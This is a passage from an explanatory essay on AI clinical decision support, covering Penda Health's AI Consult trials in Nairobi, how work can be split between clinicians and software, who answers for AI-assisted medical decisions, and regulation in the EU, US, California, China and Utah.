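The largest tests of a language model in ordinary care come from Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult that sends the officer's notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns. The officer can ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opens a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing but doesn't have to follow.

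*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) explains how Penda arrived at this design. In the first version, officers had to ask for advice, and did so in only about 60% of visits. The second version checks every visit automatically. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the rule that triggered them.

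In the first study, of 39,849 visits, independent doctors read the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, ran the study. Going by the reported figures, the reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool, and a treatment error in more than half. Reviewers that strict probably counted some gaps in the notes as errors. A tool that prompts people to write better notes would then appear to reduce errors, even if care stayed the same.

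Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

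The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions partly because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another they saw 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison. Neither figure shows a clear benefit, but treatment failed so rarely that the trial could easily have missed a small one. The researchers estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

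An expert panel in the trial also examined 1,000 red warnings and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged the officer's decision unjustified in 716 cases.

Even if officers were wrong about all of the other 82 warnings, at least 634 of those unjustified decisions concerned sound advice. So the officers' main fault, in the panel's view, was rejecting good advice or following only part of it, rather than automation bias. Urging officers in Nairobi to be more sceptical because of the experiments on wrong labels would have made things worse.

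But the panel judged the decisions from records, while the officers had met the patients. An officer may have skipped a recommended test because the patient couldn't pay for it, or because she had examined the child's ear, even though only "ear pain" was written in the note. Few patients came to harm within two weeks, which also suggests that many of the decisions the panel disliked were good enough. The trial can't show whether an officer who didn't follow a recommendation was being stubborn or knew something that wasn't in the record.

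Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining an infant. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult, which double-checks her work, and says she would have missed it on any other day. GPT-4o couldn't have heard the murmur itself, so the detection may have depended on both the officer and the tool.

### Ways to divide the work

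The simplest way to protect a doctor's judgement is to have her decide before she sees the tool's output, as the New York laboratory director does, so that she can compare two opinions formed separately. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer at once. They scored about 9 points lower on the final diagnosis and next steps, perhaps because people are reluctant to abandon an answer they have written down. Seeing the AI's answer still helped them, as their scores on those parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

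The model's second opinion may not have been fully independent. The doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the model, even though it was instructed to analyse the case first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should give the model the case without the doctor's answer.

Another method is to use the software only to check finished work, and to show the clinician nothing unless it finds a problem. Penda's tool works roughly like this, as did Northwestern's review of a million scans. This takes little time if warnings are rare, and clinicians still make most of the decisions. But it can help only if they act on the warnings, and Penda's officers often did not.

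Agarwal and colleagues' results support using a tool that shows no prediction when its confidence is low, because radiologists did worse when shown uncertain predictions. Others would go further and let software handle the clear cases alone. Both approaches look promising in a simple calculation. Suppose the tool that is wrong in 10 cases out of 100 has high confidence in 70 of them and is wrong in only 1% of those. About 9.3 of its 10 errors are then among the 30 uncertain cases. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees and wrongly overturns 6% of the correct outputs.

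| Arrangement | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The tool decides everything | 90.0 |
| The doctor reviews everything | 89.6 |
| The doctor reviews only the 30 uncertain cases | 93.4 |
| The doctor decides the 30 uncertain cases without seeing the output, and gets 80% right | 93.3 |

The same doctor lowers accuracy when she reviews every case and raises it when she concentrates on the uncertain ones. Hiding the tool's output from her makes almost no difference here, but it would be better to hide it if she judged more than 80% of the uncertain cases correctly on her own, or if the tool's guesses misled her.

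These gains depend on the tool correctly identifying the cases it is likely to get wrong. A model can give a wrong answer with high confidence, especially for patients unlike those in its training data, and nobody would check those answers. The invented example also assumes that the reviewer catches half of the errors in difficult cases, which may be difficult for her too. The Swedish mammography trial did not go this far, since a radiologist still read every image.

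### The case for less review

These experiments provide the strongest argument against keeping clinicians central. If a tool is more accurate than doctors, and doctors can't reliably tell which of its outputs are wrong, then requiring a doctor to approve every output will prevent some patients from getting a correct diagnosis. Meehl made much the same argument about clinicians and formulas, but his formulas used only a few facts about each person. A language model can use a whole case history, so a doctor who overrules it can point to fewer facts that it didn't use.

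Most of the trials used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Better models have since been released, and they probably strengthen the argument, because a tool that makes fewer mistakes leaves its reviewer less to correct. There is no reason to expect doctors to get better at spotting mistakes at the same rate, and the mistakes that remain will, if anything, be subtler.

One argument for keeping a doctor's review is that she can catch errors if the tool starts to fail. Suppose she corrects half of the tool's errors and wrongly overturns 10% of its correct outputs. When the tool is wrong in 10% of cases, her review results in 4 fewer correct decisions per 100. If dataset shift raises the error rate to 30%, her review results in 8 more. On those figures, the tool would need to have the higher error rate more than a third of the time for her review to be a net benefit, and a hospital that regularly measured its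 tools would discover the failure well before that.

The experiments show that having doctors approve finished answers one after another does harm, but not that patients would do better without doctors. GPT-4 scored 92% on cases that clinicians had already turned into a page of relevant facts, and Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists read better when they had the patient's history. A hospital can accept that routine approval does harm and still want clinicians to examine patients, give the tool information it lacks and decide the cases that are difficult for it.

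Accepting this reply means giving up the idea that a doctor's signature on every output makes care safer, and letting software decide some cases alone once a fair trial has shown that it does so well. The argument will also need updating as systems like AMIE, which already take a useful history, develop. But the clinic's doctors still made the more practical plans, and a language model cannot detect a baby's heart murmur unless somebody listens for it.

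## Who must decide and who answers for the decision

Patients might still want a doctor to make the decision even if a doctor's signature on every output doesn't make care more accurate. A woman whose operation goes badly can ask her surgeon why he recommended it, challenge his answer, and complain to the body that licenses him, none of which she can do with a risk score. This reason for keeping clinicians central could hold even if software became more accurate than every doctor. Lawmakers appeal to it when they require a human in the process, but their rules differ greatly in what that person has to do.

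### The argument from responsibility

1. When someone makes a serious decision about a patient's care, the patient deserves an explanation, a chance to question it, and someone who faces consequences if the decision was careless.
2. Software can't provide all of this.
3. So a person must.
4. A person can fairly answer for a decision only if she understood it and could have decided otherwise.
5. So a clinician should actually make the decision, and not merely put her name to it.

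The second step is less obvious than it was in Watson's day, because a language model will answer a patient's questions for as long as she likes. But its explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with how it reached its advice, and the model has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages. People who use the argument tend to skip the fourth step, but without it the argument only justifies finding somebody to blame.

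We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does if they knew how it would behave and could control it. A factory is responsible for injuries if it sells a saw with a loose blade, and the owner is responsible if they ignore the manual. *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), by the philosopher Andreas Matthias, argues that nobody meets this condition for learning machines, because their behaviour depends on what they have learned from experience, which the maker can't foresee and the operator can't inspect. On this argument, it would be unfair to blame either the maker or the operator, and it makes no sense to blame the machine.

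The responsibility gap is probably smaller in hospitals than Matthias feared. Many AI decision tools stop learning before a hospital switches them on, so the hospital can test the version it will use. Nobody could have predicted the score Epic's first sepsis model would give a particular patient, but Michigan's researchers could measure how often it missed sepsis. A hospital that knows such a figure and keeps the alert on has made a choice it can explain and defend. Similarly, the law in many places makes the keeper of a dangerous dog pay when it bites someone, even if he couldn't predict when that would happen.

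Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses using Duke's sepsis system, worries that people will be blamed for the failures of systems they barely control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, the person protects the reputation of the system and of the people who built it.

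One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude had a few minutes to work out what was wrong. They made serious mistakes, but other people had designed a system in which the pilots took over only when the task was hardest.

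A hospital that puts a clinician's name on every AI output can close a responsibility gap but create a crumple zone. Suppose it gives radiologists only 45 seconds to check each AI draft. If one of them misses a tumour, the record will show that she approved the report, but not that she had too little time to check it properly.

### Who clinicians and patients expect to blame

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, report a British study called Shared CAIRE, in which 21 doctors held mock consultations with actors. The doctors had to decide whether a patient should start insulin or have a caesarean. In most consultations they had what looked like an AI tool, but the researchers had written its outputs beforehand and made some of its advice conflict with clinical guidance.

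Every doctor said they would be liable if the patient came to harm. "You can't blame a tool for the decision you make," said one. The actors also named the doctor most often, ahead of the patient and the AI. A separate group of clinicians who read the transcripts was less sure. Lawton and colleagues say these reviewers felt strongly that the doctor would be responsible, but the reviewers named the doctor in only 30 of their 67 answers, and the hospital trust in four.

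Other doctors also expect to carry at least part of the blame. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% thought a clinician would be solely responsible for harm involving AI, and another 48% thought the clinician would share responsibility with the hospital, the developer or both. Nobody held the developer solely responsible. By contrast, *Medical Practitioners’ Acceptance and Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* found almost no concern about liability among practitioners in western China. One doctor said this was because they knew too little about such systems to worry about them.

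The British doctors were largely right about their legal position, according to Lawton and colleagues. A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI tool is liable. If she rejects the advice and the patient comes to harm, a barrister will ask why she trusted her own judgement over the tool's advice. The patient could in theory sue the software's maker instead, but British product liability law dates from the 1980s and is poorly suited to AI. Lawton and colleagues therefore call the doctor a "liability sink", after the heat sink that draws heat away from a computer chip.

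They recommend that, until the law changes, AI tools should give clinicians information without recommending a treatment. The doctors generally preferred the version that did this. It showed them figures, such as the risk that the womb would tear during labour, and left them and the patient to decide about a caesarean.

This would protect doctors from having to explain why they disagreed with the computer, but a tool that gives information can easily become one that gives advice, as happened with the fluid protocol attached to Adam Hart's sepsis alert. Lawton and colleagues warn hospitals against turning diagnostic tools into recommenders in this way. The study's funder, the MPS Foundation, belongs to a society that defends doctors against negligence claims, so it has an interest in moving liability away from doctors, though that doesn't make the legal analysis wrong.

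The study also shows a gap in the first step of the argument. In 41 of the 53 consultations with actors, the doctor didn't mention using AI, though some of these consultations didn't involve any. Most of the actors didn't mind, because they trusted the doctor. But a patient who doesn't know that a tool was used can't question its part in her treatment.

### How the public blames hospitals

*Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a doctor's involvement changes how people react to a hospital's mistake. The 299 participants in its first experiment held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone, less when a doctor and AI had worked together, and least when a doctor had acted alone.

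The second experiment, with 602 people, compared different ways for a physician and an AI to work together. In the sequential version they acted one after the other, while in the interactive version the physician worked through the case with the AI. Higher ratings mean more blame, or a greater likelihood of complaining or suing.

| Who handled the case | Hospital's responsibility | Would complain | Would take legal action |
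|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| AI and physician, sequential | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| AI and physician, interactive | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential review lowered the ratings slightly, but not by more than chance could explain. With interactive review, people blamed the hospital about as much as if no AI had been involved. They were also less likely to complain than when AI acted alone, although the difference in legal action could be due to chance. A third kind of cooperation, which the researchers called autonomous, drew as much blame as AI alone.

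The researchers, some of whom work at the Institute of Metabolic Science in Cambridge, conclude that hospitals should keep physician oversight visible and meaningful. Their results suggest that the public can tell a real review from a mere signature. But the participants were reacting to an imagined case, and someone whose own child has been harmed may not care how the doctor and the software divided the work.

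The results also show only how much participants blamed the hospital. Interactive review may have reduced that blame by shifting it to the physician, which would make the physician a better crumple zone for the hospital. A hospital that wanted only to avoid blame would make its doctors' involvement as visible as possible, whether or not it gave them time to think.

### Whether hospitals and makers could answer instead

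An obvious reply to the argument from responsibility is that somebody can be liable for a decision they didn't personally make. When a laboratory machine measures a patient's potassium level, no doctor repeats the measurement by hand. If the machine is wrong, the laboratory or the manufacturer can answer for it. New Zealand goes further and compensates people for injuries caused by treatment without requiring proof that anyone was at fault.

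The EU has already made it easier to sue software companies. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, explicitly counts software as a product. A court can presume a product was defective if its technical complexity makes the defect too hard for the injured person to prove. The directive won't apply in Britain.

Moving liability towards makers and hospitals would also give the people who can fix a tool more reason to do so. A nurse can't retrain a sepsis model, but its maker can, and the hospital can switch it off. *AI healthcare tools with bias need to be pulled* (Southwick, 2026) reports that Avishkar Sharma, who directs AI at Jefferson Health, wants hospitals to pull a biased tool immediately, as they would a contaminated batch of anaesthetic. Lawton and colleagues advise hospitals not to buy software that recommends treatments unless its maker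 agrees to share the losses from bad advice or product liability already covers them. This is good advice, but a small hospital may struggle to get such terms from a supplier as large as Epic.

The reply succeeds for compensation, since it makes little difference to a patient whether the money comes from a doctor's insurer or a software company's. It also partly succeeds for explanations. Suppose a screening programme lets software clear low-risk mammograms by itself, after a trial has shown that this misses no more cancers than radiologists do. If the software misses a woman's cancer, the programme can tell her why it adopted the policy and what the trial found. That may be a better explanation than one from a radiologist who can only say, "I looked and saw nothing."

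But an institution can't easily give a patient what she needs before a decision. A woman choosing between two kinds of chemotherapy needs someone who can explain why one of them is on offer, hear that she dreads nausea, and change the plan. Compensation afterwards doesn't replace that conversation. So the argument supports each patient's claim to a clinician who understands her care and can change it. It doesn't require a clinician to approve every output that contributed to that care, and it doesn't support approval by someone too rushed to disagree.

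### Rules that a human must be able to overrule the software

Some laws require only that a person be able to reject the software's output. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the current wording published by the European Commission, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Makers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias.

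A tool that met these requirements would be safer than one without an override button. But the article covers only what a human must be able to do, so a hospital could have a tool that meets them and staff who never overrule it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, since deliberately wrong advice misled even doctors trained in AI.

The AI Act has a stronger rule for certain systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other bodily features. Nobody may act on the result until two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions for policing and borders. Lawmakers chose not to require such a check for medical software. That was probably wise, since checking every output twice would take more staff time than most tools save. But it means Article 14 does not guarantee that a doctor has reviewed the case. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human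 oversight needs* quotes one expert's complaint that too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea."

Another provision of the Act does more for staff, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that punished nurses for disagreeing with a tool would struggle to claim it had given them authority. How much this protects anyone will depend on whether regulators look at staffing and discipline or only at a written policy.

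An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed these duties for European hospitals, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). For stand-alone systems in areas the Act lists as high-risk, which include software for sorting emergency patients, the date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, it moved to August 2, 2028. These products include medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, which adds that lawmakers rejected a proposal to remove medical devices from the Act's direct requirements. Europe's existing rules for medical devices continue to apply in the meantime.

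The United States uses the possibility of human review differently, to decide which software the FDA will leave alone. The agency's reading of the law is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding. Software for health professionals escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
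2. It works from medical information about the patient, or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision with recommendations and doesn't dictate the decision.
4. It lets the professional "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language where a recommendation comes from, which data the software used, how well it did in testing, and what is missing from the patient's record. A cancer tool that followed this advice would have to tell doctors if its rankings came from a panel of experts, which some of Watson's customers would have found useful to know.

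But the condition requires only that the doctor be able to check the tool, so the software is exempt even if she never opens the explanation. The FDA doesn't check exempt software before sale because the doctor can check it herself. If she doesn't, nobody independent of the maker may have checked it. An explanation can also make wrong advice more persuasive, as citations did in the previous section's experiment.

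The FDA says that software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, because people need time to review anything. So software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack may be exempt, while software that predicts one in the next 24 hours remains a device. On that reasoning, an alert for sepsis within hours would also remain a device. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't defined "time critical". Classifying the alert as a device doesn't give the nurse who receives it more time to review it.

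The 2026 guidance also relaxed the rules on single recommendations. Since 2022 the FDA had expected exempt software to offer a list of options, and critics complained that this forced developers to invent alternatives even when guidelines clearly favoured one treatment, according to Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026). The agency now says it won't enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes the change as part of a more hands-off approach that lets more products go on sale without FDA review.

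The critics had a point, because a list with two useless options doesn't make anyone think harder. But a list of real options at least reminds a doctor that there is a choice to make. Under the new policy, somebody has to decide that only one option is appropriate before the doctor sees it, and that will usually be the software's maker.

### Rules that a human must decide

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, or SB 1120, goes further than either of these, but it applies to insurers. Since January 2025, insurers in the state may not let software alone refuse, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed doctor or other competent professional must make that decision, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software can still approve care by itself, which is reasonable because patients rarely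 need protection from an approval.

The best-known dispute behind such laws concerns nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compared older patients with millions of earlier ones to estimate how long they would need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, families sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, claiming that it had used these estimates to cut off payment for care. One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. According to the lawsuit, the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, although his doctors thought he still needed it, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year.

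UnitedHealth replied that nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. It called the tool a guide to the help a patient might need, and said that its medical directors decide according to Medicare's criteria. So the two sides disagree about the role of the humans as well as the software. STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the tool's estimates, and later within 1%. If that is right, the employees were formally allowed to depart from the estimates but would have missed their targets by going beyond those limits.

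The plaintiffs also claim that the tool has an error rate of 90%, because more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed. This is a poor estimate of accuracy, since by their own account only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That would mean two appeals for every 1,000 refusals, probably from people with good cases and persistent relatives. The other 998 refusals might be mostly right or mostly wrong. The figures do show that a right of appeal is a weak substitute for a proper decision in the first place, since hardly anybody uses it.

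In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several of the claims but let the families pursue UnitedHealth for breach of contract. The company's policy documents had described physicians and clinical staff as making the decisions. An insurer can therefore face liability for promising its customers a human decision and not providing one, even without a law specific to AI.

SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped Lokken even if he had lived in California. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the federal insurance for older people, and federal law prevents states from regulating most of what those plans do. Federal rules from 2024 do require these plans to consider each patient's circumstances, and the agency that runs Medicare has said that an algorithm's prediction can't be the only reason for ending care.

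A doctor who is legally required to make a decision can still do no more than sign it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, another insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the software involved was a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that the patients had already received their treatment. The case still shows how quickly a doctor can formally make a decision. SB 1120 is better drafted than a bare signature requirement because it requires reviewers to consider the patient's history, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. To enforce it, though, a regulator would need to look at how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software.

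China has a similar rule for prescriptions. In 2022, its National Health Commission issued regulations for online medical care that require the doctor who sees the patient to write the prescription personally. They forbid using AI to generate prescriptions automatically or to replace the doctor. This still allows software to suggest a drug to a doctor who then prescribes it.

The Chinese rule makes it clear who must answer for a prescription, which helps a patient who wants to complain. It does less to ensure that the doctor has thought about the prescription, because an online doctor who spends five seconds agreeing with a suggested drug has still written it. The rule also applies however safe the software becomes, so patients who struggle to see a doctor would have to keep waiting even after a good trial showed that software could handle simple prescriptions alone.

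### Utah's experiment without a signature

Utah, by contrast, began a pilot with the company Doctronic in January 2026 in which AI can renew some prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The state suspended some of its usual rules to allow this. At the launch, the state and the company said the pilot covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excluded opioid painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections. A patient answers the software's questions and pays $4. If the software finds a reason for concern, it refers the patient to a doctor.

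Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the software works alone. Even if they find no dangerous mistakes in those 250, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. That would be far too high for a service that renewed prescriptions for a million people. The initial review can catch a badly faulty system, but it is too small to establish that a good one is safe enough, so the state will also have to track what happens to patients later.

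Doctronic's other evidence was a comparison of 500 urgent care cases, in which its treatment plans matched those of doctors 99.2% of the time. This is another measure of concordance, with the same weakness as in the studies of Watson. Urgent care also differs from renewing a prescription, where the main danger is that something has changed since a doctor first chose the drug. For example, a woman taking an ACE inhibitor for high blood pressure may have become pregnant, and the drug can seriously harm the fetus. Software can ask about pregnancy every time, perhaps more reliably than a busy doctor, but the patient has to know she is pregnant and say so.

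Nobody has to pretend to have reviewed the renewals that the software handles alone, so the pilot creates no human "crumple zone" to absorb blame for the software's mistakes. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for its AI, which puts into practice the argument that a company can answer for a decision. A doctor originally chose the drug, so the patient can still ask that doctor about the treatment as a whole. The renewals that the software replaced often involved no real review, since clinics commonly approve repeat prescriptions without seeing the patient.

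The same arrangement would be much harder to justify for a first prescription, because the patient has to choose whether to start a drug and may need to weigh its side effects with someone who can examine her.

### Who gets the information to review a tool

A rule that relies on clinicians to check software can work only if they can find out how the software was built and tested. In the United States, one agency now relies on such checks, while the federal office that regulates electronic health records has proposed to drop requirements that support them. According to a KFF Health News report carried by HealthDay (2026), the proposal would end the requirement for "model cards", which let a clinician see with a click how an AI tool was developed and tested. It would also relax the requirement that companies test their record systems on real doctors and nurses. One industry executive thinks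 companies would still have to do these tests but would no longer have to report the results. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the proposal was still pending in May.

The administration argues that fewer requirements will bring more innovation and competition. The argument has some merit, because large companies can handle paperwork more easily than new ones, and two companies, Epic and Oracle Health, had more than 70% of the hospital market for record systems in a 2022 study. Officials also say that few clinicians used the model cards in their first year.

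Raj Ratwani, a MedStar Health researcher who studies how people interact with technology, worries that record systems will become harder to understand. He says a doctor ordering Tylenol may already have to choose from 30 versions. A confusing screen can undermine a doctor's control over a decision as much as a lack of authority can, because she may sign for something she didn't mean to order. The American Hospital Association and the American College of Physicians both objected to losing the model cards. The College warned that a lack of clarity could increase the cost of liability, which makes sense if doctors have to answer for tools they can't investigate.

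Low use by individual clinicians is a weak reason to abolish the cards. A nurse with a deteriorating patient can't be expected to stop and read about a model's training data. The card is more useful to the committee that decides whether to buy the tool, where to set its threshold and when to switch it off. The committee's members have the time to read the card and the power to act on it, so it is fair to hold them responsible for the result.
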